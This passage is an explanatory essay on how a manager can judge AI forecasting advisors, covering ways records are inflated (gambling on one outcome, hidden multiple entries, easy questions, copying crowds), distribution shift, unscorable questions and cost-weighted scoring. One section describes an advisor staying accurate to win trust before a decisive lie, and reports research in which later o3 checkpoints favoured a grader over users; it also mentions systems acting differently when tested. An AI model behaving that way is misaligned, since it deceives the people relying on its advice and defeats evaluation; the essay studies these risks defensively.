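The main guarantees of both tests assume that one of the experts knows the truth. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Olszewski and Sandroni later showed that if a comparative test is sure to accept an expert who knows the truth, two ignorant experts can each pass it without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version that two ignorant experts almost never pass together, but it also fails some experts who know the truth. The comparison also loses its power if an impostor knows in advance how its rival will answer, because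 it can then prepare for the rival's forecasts as it would for a fixed test. C's developer might be able to arrange this by sending each question to A first.

No AI advisor knows the true probabilities of tariffs and strikes, so the theorems don't apply directly to the manager's choice. The likelihood ratio is still a sensible way to find out which of two advisors is closer to the truth. She should focus on questions where A and C disagree strongly, because the others hardly affect the result.

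*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes a contract for two experts. Each receives a small fee plus the amount by which its Brier score beats the other's, or pays the difference if it does worse. An informed expert expects to profit, while an ignorant and very cautious one refuses the contract because its rival might be informed. In theory, this works with a single question. But two ignorant experts who give identical forecasts both collect the fee, so the manager shouldn't use the contract with two brands of the same model.

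### Betting the whole record on one guess

Paleka and colleagues describe a method simpler than minimax strategies that developers can use to improve a record. In their example, a system answers questions about American politics in 2025 before the 2024 presidential election. Many of the answers depend on who wins. An honest forecaster averages over both possibilities, but a system has a better chance of topping the ranking if it picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain.

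Suppose the Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to win an election, and each of 20 questions has a 90% chance of resolving Yes if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats win. The table gives the expected Brier scores of three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Republicans win | Democrats win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bets on the Republicans, says 90% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
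| Bets on the Democrats, says 10% | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster has by far the best average and will almost never come first.

A proper scoring rule doesn't stop forecasters from exaggerating to win a contest. Honest forecasts get the best expected score under such a rule, but the prize depends on rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who want to beat each other should usually exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two people both think an event is 60% likely, and a single prize goes to the better score. If one says 60%, the other can say 61% and win whenever the event happens. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted trying to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". A leaderboard without prizes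 creates the same incentive if customers choose the top-ranked advisor.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, propose a lottery as the remedy. Each question awards one point, and a forecaster's chance of winning it rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the others' average. Whoever collects the most points wins the prize. If the tariff question worked this way and the tariff came, A, B and C would have chances of 21%, 35% and 44% of winning the point. Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score and therefore its chance of winning each point, so honesty is the best strategy.

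This holds only if the forecasters consider the questions independent, and in the election example they don't. Holding one lottery for the whole contest, with odds based on total scores, would keep honest forecasting the best strategy even when they don't. But the best forecaster would win only slightly more often than the others, which is a serious drawback if the goal is to identify the best.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and starting each test from a different date, so that any given election is uncertain in only one test. They say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble like this, since the models may not be consistent enough to make the same assumption across many questions. Even if nobody intends to gamble, when many overconfident models enter and their guesses differ, one of them will probably guess right and lead the table. The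 manager can look for signs of gambling by splitting each record into batches and checking for a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

### Entering many versions

A developer can also enter several advisors privately and publish only the best score. If it enters both of the gamblers in the table, one of them will almost certainly score about 0.09.

A developer can turn luck into a better record by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

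B's record covers 120 questions. Over that many, picking the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions could improve the Brier score by nearly 0.04 through luck alone. That is as large as the gap between A and C in the manager's first table.

Entering several versions openly does little harm. For example, anyone can see that Preseen had two bots in the top five of Metaculus's spring tournament. The defense against hidden entries is to require developers to register every version before the questions open, and to publish all the results. A buyer who can't enforce this can instead ask for the chosen version's score on questions that opened after the developer chose it.

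### Choosing easy questions

An advisor that knows only the base rate b of a type of event, and always forecasts it, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. If a developer's system has no skill beyond this, it averages 0.25 on 100 questions of the first kind. When the developer adds 100 questions of the second kind, the average falls to 0.149, slightly better than B's 0.15.

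The same arithmetic hides real skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 other questions. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess on the other questions averages 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events that does better than guessing on the other questions, scoring 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

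An advisor can also make questions easier by waiting to answer them. A forecast made the day before a vote is usually better than one made six months earlier, and a record without forecast dates won't show the difference.

The best defense is for someone other than the developer to choose the questions and set a common deadline, as Metaculus does when it closes each question to bots after ninety minutes. When the developer has chosen the questions, the manager can ask what a forecaster using only base rates would have scored on them. If B's developer can't tell her, she can't judge whether a score of 0.15 is good.

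### Copying the crowd

Many test questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already published their estimates. An AI system can find these estimates in its training data or through a search. Paleka and colleagues mention a question on the site Manifold about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A system that copied the current estimate would match the human crowd and might appear to have comparable judgment.

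The problem is worst when a benchmark scores unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, because a system that copies the crowd then gets a perfect provisional score.

An advisor that copies market prices can still be useful, because a market price is often the best estimate available. But the user could have looked up the price for free. The manager would also be wrong to treat the market and an advisor that copied it as two independent opinions. And if there is no market on her tariff question, an advisor that earned its record this way will have nothing to copy.

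Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the system improves on it. An advisor that copies the crowd then scores zero. This also changes what the record measures, because an advisor can be good at correcting a market's forecast and still be poor at forecasting without one. For a question like the manager's, a better test would use new questions on which nobody has published a forecast.

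### Accurate now, in order to be trusted later

All of these methods make an advisor look more accurate than it is. But an advisor can be as accurate as its record suggests and still be dangerous, if it gives good advice only to gain enough influence that people will follow one piece of bad advice.

*A Theory of Credibility* (1985), by the economist Joel Sobel, models this possibility. An adviser is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the decision-maker doesn't know which. In each round, the adviser learns the truth and either reports it honestly or lies. The decision-maker acts on the report and then discovers the truth. Some rounds matter more than others. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy and ends its influence.

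An enemy has to decide when a lie is worth losing its reputation. Suppose the manager will face 20 decisions worth $1,000 each and then one worth $100,000. The enemy loses the value of a decision when it reports honestly and gains the same amount when it lies successfully. If it lies on the first decision, it gains $1,000 and the manager never listens to it again. If it tells the truth 20 times and then lies, it loses $20,000 and gains $100,000, so it does better by waiting, with a net gain of $80,000.

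The manager then learns nothing from the 20 honest answers, because a friend and an enemy would both have given them. If she was 90% sure at the start that the adviser was a friend, she should still be 90% sure before the big decision. More honest answers wouldn't change this, as long as everyone can see that a much larger prize is coming.

When the stakes are more even, an enemy has less reason to wait, and in Sobel's analysis it may lie with some probability in any round. Honest answers then count as evidence. If an enemy would lie 10% of the time on each question, 20 honest answers should raise the manager's confidence from 90% to almost 99%. This gives her a reason to increase the stakes gradually. She can also hide which questions matter most to her, so that an enemy can't tell when to lie.

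Forecasts are harder to check than the reports in Sobel's model because one outcome can't show that a probability was dishonest. If C believed a tariff was 30% likely but said 80%, it could blame bad luck when no tariff came. In 1992, Bénabou and Laroque extended the model to advisors with imperfect information and showed that such advisors can mislead people repeatedly, since their lies look like honest mistakes. For the big decision, the manager should therefore find out who would profit from a wrong answer. If C's developer also sells the part, she should consult an advisor whose developer doesn't.

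Sobel's enemy has fixed aims and plans ahead. The evidence about AI systems so far shows something less dramatic, which is that training by reward can teach a model to please whoever scores it, even against the wishes of the people it is supposed to serve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

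The experiment didn't test forecasting, and it doesn't show that any model gives accurate advice now so that it can deceive people later, or that commercial advisors behave like these research versions. When real events determine the score, a model can score well only by being accurate or by using tricks like the ones above. The risk is greater when people grade advice by how much they like it, because a model can then score well by telling them what they want to hear. A forecasting record wouldn't reveal this habit. The manager can check for it with a flip test, asking B about the tariff twice and changing only the answer she seems to want.

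## From scored questions to questions nobody can score

Even an honest record covers only the questions that somebody scored. Suppose most of A's 300 questions were about events due within a month, such as next week's exchange rate. The manager wants to know about a tariff within six months, and then about a factory that would take ten years to pay for itself. This difference between the questions an advisor was scored on and those it is now asked is called distribution shift.

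Questions that can be scored may differ from those that can't in two ways. The mix of questions may change, for example from mostly short-range to mostly long-range. Or the relation between evidence and answer may change, so that the same news points to a different outcome. A user can often correct for the first change but rarely for the second.

### Reweighting the record

Set the manager's earlier figures aside and suppose that A and B had these average Brier scores.

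| Advisor | Short-range questions | Long-range questions | Record that is 90% short-range | Task that is 90% long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.146 | 0.194 |

B scores higher than A on the task, even though A scores higher on the record and neither advisor has changed. The manager calculates the last column by multiplying each advisor's score on each kind of question by that kind's share of the task and adding the results. B is the better choice when more than about 29% of the manager's questions are long-range.

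Reweighting makes the average noisier. If each record has 300 questions, only 30 are long-range, but they now get 90% of the weight, so the reweighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 37 questions. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the advisors answered different questions, B's lead of 0.086 is only about 1.8 standard errors.

If none of the 300 questions had been long-range, the manager would have had no score to reweight. She might use the longest-range questions available, but she could infer little about accuracy on ten-year questions from a record on six-month ones unless she knew how accuracy declines with range.

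Reweighting doesn't help when the relation between evidence and answer has changed. Suppose that under the last government one tariff threat in five led to a tariff, and A learned to say 20% whenever a minister made a threat. Its expected Brier score on those questions was 0.16. A new government carries out 70% of its threats. If A keeps saying 20%, its expected score will be 0.46, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Even if the manager counted only past questions about tariff threats, A's score on them would still be 0.16.

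A may well read about the new government and adjust. But the manager can learn how well A adjusts only if A's record covers earlier changes of this kind.

Several kinds of question are missing from most records, or nearly so.

| Kind | The manager's question | Why records leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Will the tariff still be in force in 2040? | The answer comes too late |
| Conditional | If the tariff comes, will the supplier raise its prices? | There is nothing to score if the tariff never comes |
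| Causal | Would the tariff itself make the supplier raise its prices? | Nobody can observe the same year both with and without the tariff |
| Very unlikely | Will a war close the port this year? | Almost every outcome is No |
| Evaluative | Would it be wrong to leave smaller firms without the part? | No event settles it |

### Distant questions

Predictions made decades ahead are often too vague to grade reliably, as the dispute over Kurzweil's record showed. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that even a precise prediction can become impossible to check if the government stops reliably measuring the predicted quantity.

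*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock's project asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely each of about twenty countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 it also asked 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

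On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be luck. With longer forecasts, errors grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures discrimination in these long-range forecasts, which is the chance that a case where the event happened received a higher probability than a case where it didn't. For 25-year nuclear forecasts, this was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists, a wider gap than at shorter range. For border forecasts, it was only 86% even at five years.

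These results suggest that skill can last over long horizons on some subjects. In the study, accuracy declined faster on the subject where specialists had no short-range advantage, so the manager can check whether an advisor does better than a simple baseline on short-range questions about the same subject.

But two subjects are weak evidence for a general rule. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' lead rests largely on three countries, even though the significance test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate results. The forecasters also had only about a minute per country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. About 65% of their answers were 0%. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose easy questions from a calm period of history.

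The 1997 forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave it an 11% chance and the others gave it 18%. Over 100 years, the two groups gave it 40% and 42%. Since they nearly agreed about the 100-year risk, knowing which group had been more accurate didn't help narrow the estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range views in a larger group. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, it asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, with some questions reaching to 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyzes the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. Participants' accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the long-term risks were. Someone who listened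 only to the most accurate participants would have heard much the same range of views on those risks as someone who listened to the whole group.

This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for distant questions, because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100. Accuracy over 38 questions is also partly luck, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a direct comparison of short-range and medium-range accuracy.

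### Conditional and causal questions

A forecaster's answer to a conditional question can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, 1,000 conditional questions will produce only about 100 scores.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but expected it to improve gradually. They were working on a new test.

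The leading systems have changed so much in a year that the old result may no longer apply to them. Still, it shows that a good record on ordinary questions didn't carry over to a kind of question that looks very similar. Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that jointly forecasts the outcomes with and without the condition, to keep the two answers coherent.

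Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Suppose relations between the manager's country and the supplier's are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are bad, there is an 80% chance of a tariff and a 60% chance that the supplier raises its prices. If they are good, both chances are 20%. The tariff itself does not affect the prices.

The correct conditional forecasts are then a 52% chance of higher prices if the tariff comes and 28% if it doesn't. The tariff adds nothing to the risk, because the difference arises from bad relations, which make both the tariff and higher prices more likely. But the manager might conclude from the forecasts that the tariff adds 24 percentage points.

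One possible remedy Alexander describes is to ask for separate forecasts for each set of conditions. When relations are bad, the chance of higher prices is 60% with or without the tariff, and when they are good it is 20% either way, so the difference between the tariff and no-tariff forecasts disappears. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system.

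The answer depends on which factors the advisor holds constant. If it leaves out one that affects both the tariff and the prices, it will attribute part of that factor's effect to the tariff. If it holds constant something that the tariff changes, such as the supplier's costs, it will miss part of the tariff's effect. At least one company already does something similar, but according to Alexander, nobody has studied how well it works.

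### Very unlikely events and questions of value

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading language models estimate the chances of global catastrophes. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median estimate of 0.47% for AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population before the end of 2030, and 6% by 2050. The institute cites AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench as a reason to take the estimates seriously.

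That parity doesn't help anyone choose among the four models. For 2050, their estimates range from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the lower figure were right, it would typically take the outcomes of about 80 independent questions of the same kind to favor that figure over the higher one by 20 to 1. But there is only one such question, and nobody can score it for decades unless the catastrophe happens sooner.

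Some of the dashboard's estimates are also conditional. Each model first predicted how capable the best AI would be in March 2027. When the models assumed a higher level, one they thought had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, their estimates of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Checking that factor would require many outcomes from worlds with faster progress and many from worlds with slower progress.

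Questions of value are often mixed with factual ones, as when the manager asks which trade policy her company should support. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which for him includes forecasting, policy and philosophy. People who build things usually get clearer feedback and can make more precise models. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields, and political bias is a greater danger. An AI system's success at writing software is therefore weak evidence that it gives good policy advice.

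Finnveden proposes experiments to find out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in areas that are hard to verify. To score such an experiment, a tester needs some questions with known answers. The tester then has to assume that the kinds of argument that helped on those questions also help where no answer is available.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts about AI can already be checked against outcomes, and they show that good general forecasters can do badly on a particular subject. In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted how well AI would do on three benchmarks and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

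| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. The evidence is weaker than that, because all four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved. Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. A user who compared only their overall records would have had no reason to prefer the experts on AI.

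More recent forecasts have had the same problem. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September.

Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated progress, though the experts came closest. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics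 benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

Part of the reason may be a habit of expecting slow change, which works on most subjects. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Forecasters were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. On questions like these, the habit earns a forecaster a good record. But AI progress sped up around 2024, and Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

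Even forecasters who know the field well have made this mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with a 50% success rate. The best model then managed about five hours, and she expected about 24 hours by December. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative.

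Not all forecasts of AI were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they were 20 percentage points too low. The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

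The verdict on a forecaster also depends on what is measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. The extrapolated figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. So a forecaster who underestimated AI progress on benchmarks may still have overestimated it on ordinary work.

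People who have been right about AI technology may be poor guides to its politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to become agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was wrong that the internet would split into separate ideological networks, and he overestimated how much AI propaganda there would be. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

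Nardo argues that forecasters earned their reputations by extending trends on graphs, and that this method can't predict how voters or presidents will respond to AI. The evidence comes mainly from one forecaster and a few predictions, some of them vague, so it can't show how much accuracy differs between the two kinds of question. But it fits the results for superforecasters, who are known for predicting politics and did worst on AI. If C earned its record on technical trends, the manager should give it little weight on a tariff, which depends on political decisions.

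### How general is forecasting skill?

One reason to think forecasting skill is general is that good forecasters use methods that help on almost any subject. They find out how often similar things have happened and then adjust for what is different this time. An advisor that does this well on elections probably does it fairly well on strikes.

Some of the evidence already mentioned supports this view. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. Educated members of the public did far worse, equivalent to the third percentile of participants. Tetlock's border specialists had no advantage over generalists. The founder who told Alexander that his company's AI was beating the stock market also said it had beaten two prediction markets by similar margins, though this is only his account.

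How much general skill helps depends on the correlation between advisors' true skill on the scored questions and on the new ones. Call it r, and suppose that both kinds of skill follow a bell curve. If the manager picks two advisors at random, the one that is truly better on the scored questions is also better on the new ones with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin is in radians. This is 60% for a correlation of 0.3, 67% for 0.5 and 80% for 0.8. So even a fairly high correlation leaves the worse advisor on top one time in three. The odds are better when the two advisors are far apart, and close to even when they are nearly equal, as leading bots often are. General skill therefore gives the manager a good reason to reject an advisor with a very bad record, but not much reason to choose first place over third.

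A tester can estimate r between two kinds of scored questions by giving both kinds to the same advisors. Nobody can measure r for distant or evaluative questions, so the manager has to guess it from the most similar kind that somebody has scored.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Without outcomes, a tester can still check whether an advisor's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose C gives the tariff an 80% chance and, when asked separately, gives a 40% chance that there will be no tariff. If C bet on its own forecasts, it would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the tariff comes, and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so C would lose 20 cents whatever happened, and the size of this guaranteed loss measures the inconsistency.

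Conditional forecasts allow a similar check. Suppose C gives the tariff a 50% chance, and gives higher prices a 52% chance with the tariff and 28% without it. C should then give higher prices a 40% chance overall. A computer can generate thousands of linked questions like these about events in any year. In experiments with AI forecasters, more consistent systems tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were of little use.

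Forecasts for different horizons should fit together too. If the risk of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, its risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk of an event stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that their forecasters' 10-year and 25-year answers differed from what a constant risk would imply by about 8 percentage points on average. People who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years mostly raised their estimates for the longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. They could have reasonably expected the risk to fall.

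The dashboard's median estimates are 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. They pass the basic test that a cumulative risk can't go down, but so would estimates ten times smaller. The median estimates imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.1% until 2030, 0.3% from then until 2050, and 0.14% afterwards, so a reader can ask why the risk should be highest between 2030 and 2050.

Consistency checks can expose confusion, but an advisor can be consistent and wrong. One that wrongly assumes every trade dispute ends in a tariff can still give answers that fit together. Developers can also make a system calculate some of its answers from the others, as FutureSearch does in part by forecasting both branches together. This may improve the forecasts, but it makes consistency weaker evidence of the advisor's judgment.

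### Scoring against another panel

A tester can also compare an advisor's forecast with a trusted panel's and penalize the squared difference. This gives a score immediately, even for a question about 2100.

The method works well if the panel's errors are random and unrelated to the advisors' errors. Over many questions, such errors add about the same amount to every advisor's average penalty, so the ranking doesn't change. The method fails if the panel is biased, because advisors with the same bias get the best scores.

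The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, putting it at 2%. Opus 5's forecast is half a percentage point from that figure, while GPT-6 Astra's is 5.5 points away. If the experts have underestimated the danger, as forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, scoring advisors by how close they are to the experts' estimate could reward the worse forecast. Another reason for caution is that Metaculus's GPT-4.1 bot did worse with a prompt optimized for agreement with community forecasts.

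*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, calls for forecasting tournaments that still hold people strictly accountable for short-term accuracy. A tester could choose a panel from those who do well. This would exclude people who are bad at forecasting in general, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to expect the panel's views on distant risks to be better than anyone else's.

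A later panel is a better standard than a present one. In 2030, a tester could score today's forecasts for 2040 against the estimates of a new panel, which would have about four more years of events to draw on. The advisors couldn't copy those estimates now, although the advisors and the panel could still share a mistaken assumption.

### Simulated worlds

For causal questions, a tester needs to see what would have happened otherwise. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which players build up rival nations. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on from the same position many times.

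Suppose a player is considering a trade embargo. The researcher runs the game 1,000 times with the embargo and 1,000 times without it, and counts how often a war follows. The standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 percentage points. If war follows in 45% of the runs with the embargo and 30% of those without it, the embargo raises the risk by about 15 points. An AI system that predicted a 40-point increase was wrong, and bad luck can't explain the error the way it could after a single real event.

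The researcher can also compare a system's errors on ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game. This would reveal a system that does well on ordinary questions but mistakes correlation for causation. The game can't show whether a system understands real trade ministers, and its rules never change, so it doesn't test how well a system notices when the relation between evidence and outcome changes. Alexander hopes the gaps in performance between the three kinds of question are similar in the game and in the world. That is itself an assumption about transfer, and it could fail if a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

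For distant questions, Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data. A model that had read nothing written after 1990 could forecast events up to 2015, and a tester could score the forecasts the same day. This would avoid the leaks that spoil ordinary backtests, as long as no later text got into the training data. It would also produce hundreds of scored 25-year forecasts, where only a few exist now. But they would all come from the same period, and a method that predicted 2015 well from 1990 might do badly on 2051 if AI changes how quickly the world develops.

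## What average accuracy leaves out when the stakes are high

Even if A and B are exactly as accurate on the manager's own questions as on their scored ones, she could lose money by choosing the one with the better average, because a Brier score weights every question equally and some of her mistakes cost far more than others.

This example again uses new figures. Each year 1,000 batches of the imported part arrive, and ten each have a fault that will start a fire and cost her $100,000. An inspection costs $2,000 and always finds the fault, so it pays to inspect any batch with more than a 2% chance of a fire. A gives every batch a 1% chance. B gives a 20% chance to 100 batches, including all ten faulty ones, and 0% to the other 900.

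| Advisor | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Inspections | Fires | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0 | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| B | 0.0100 | 100 | 0 | $200,000 |

A has the slightly better score but prevents no fires. It is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of the batches are faulty, but it has no discrimination. B flags every faulty batch but exaggerates the danger, because only 10% of the batches it flags are faulty. The exaggeration raises B's Brier score by 0.0010, while its discrimination lowers the score by only 0.0009. But the exaggeration doesn't change the manager's decision, because she would still inspect the flagged batches if B put their risk at 10%.

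### The decisions behind a score

A's narrow win depends on decisions that the manager doesn't face. If inspections didn't cost $2,000, the threshold for inspecting and the cost of following each advisor would be different.

| Cost of one inspection | It pays to inspect above | Total cost with A | Total cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| $2,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
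| $5,000 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $50,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

B is the better advisor for anyone with a threshold below 10%. A is better between 10% and 20%, where B's exaggeration leads to inspections that aren't worth the cost. Above 20%, nobody inspects anything, so the two are equally good.

A's better score reflects all these thresholds because a proper scoring rule averages over them. Mark Schervish proved this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). The Brier score, which weights thresholds equally, is the easiest case to check. If we measure money in units of the cost of one fire, an inspection costs c, which is also the threshold. Leaving a faulty batch alone then costs 1 − c more than inspecting it would, and inspecting a sound batch wastes c.

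Suppose an advisor gives a batch probability p. If the batch is faulty, everyone with a threshold above p leaves it alone and makes the first mistake. If it is sound, everyone with a threshold below p inspects it and makes the second. Adding up the waste over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

faulty batch: ∫ (1 − c) dc from p to 1 = (1 − p)²/2

sound batch: ∫ c dc from 0 to p = p²/2

which is half the Brier score in both cases. A wins because its advantage among users with thresholds between 10% and 20% slightly outweighs B's advantage among everyone below 10%.

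The log score weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a 2% threshold counts about 13 times as much as a 50% one. B does better on this score, averaging −0.036 to A's −0.056. But the log score isn't a reliable substitute for the manager's own costs. If B had given just one faulty batch a 0% chance of being faulty, its log score would have been minus infinity, although following B would still have cost only about $300,000.

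She can instead choose weights to match her business. If she knows only that her threshold is between 1% and 5%, she can average the waste over that range, which comes to $970,000 for A and $270,000 for B. Narrowing the range discards evidence, as with the rule centred on 35%, and here the comparison depends heavily on ten faulty batches. B's success with them can't be luck, since a random 100 batches would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of including all ten. But ten batches are too few to show how often B would miss a faulty one next year.

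### How much a clean record proves

If an advisor makes a serious error with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

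Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. The exact equation in the first step is better for very short records. B caught all ten faulty batches, but by that equation it may still miss up to 26% of faulty batches.

Suppose that in 300 questions A has never given a probability below 5% to something that then happened. The rule of three puts the rate of such misses below about 1%. If the manager makes 50 decisions a year in which such a miss would be ruinous, a 1% rate still means a 39% chance of at least one in the first year.

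How long a record she needs depends on what an error costs compared with what she gains by relying on the advisor. If using A in place of a human analyst saves g per decision and a serious error costs L, A is worth using as long as its serious-error rate is below g/L. To establish this at 95% confidence, she needs about 3L/g trials without a serious error. With savings of $200 per decision, that means 1,500 trials if an error costs $100,000 and 150,000 if it costs $10 million.

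One error in the record raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and requiring 99% confidence with a clean record raises it to 4.6/n. As with average scores, correlated trials count for less than independent ones. The rule also assumes that future decisions resemble past ones, so it guarantees nothing if the mix of questions changes, or if an advisor behaves well only until the stakes are high enough to make misleading its user worthwhile.

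### The limits of testing

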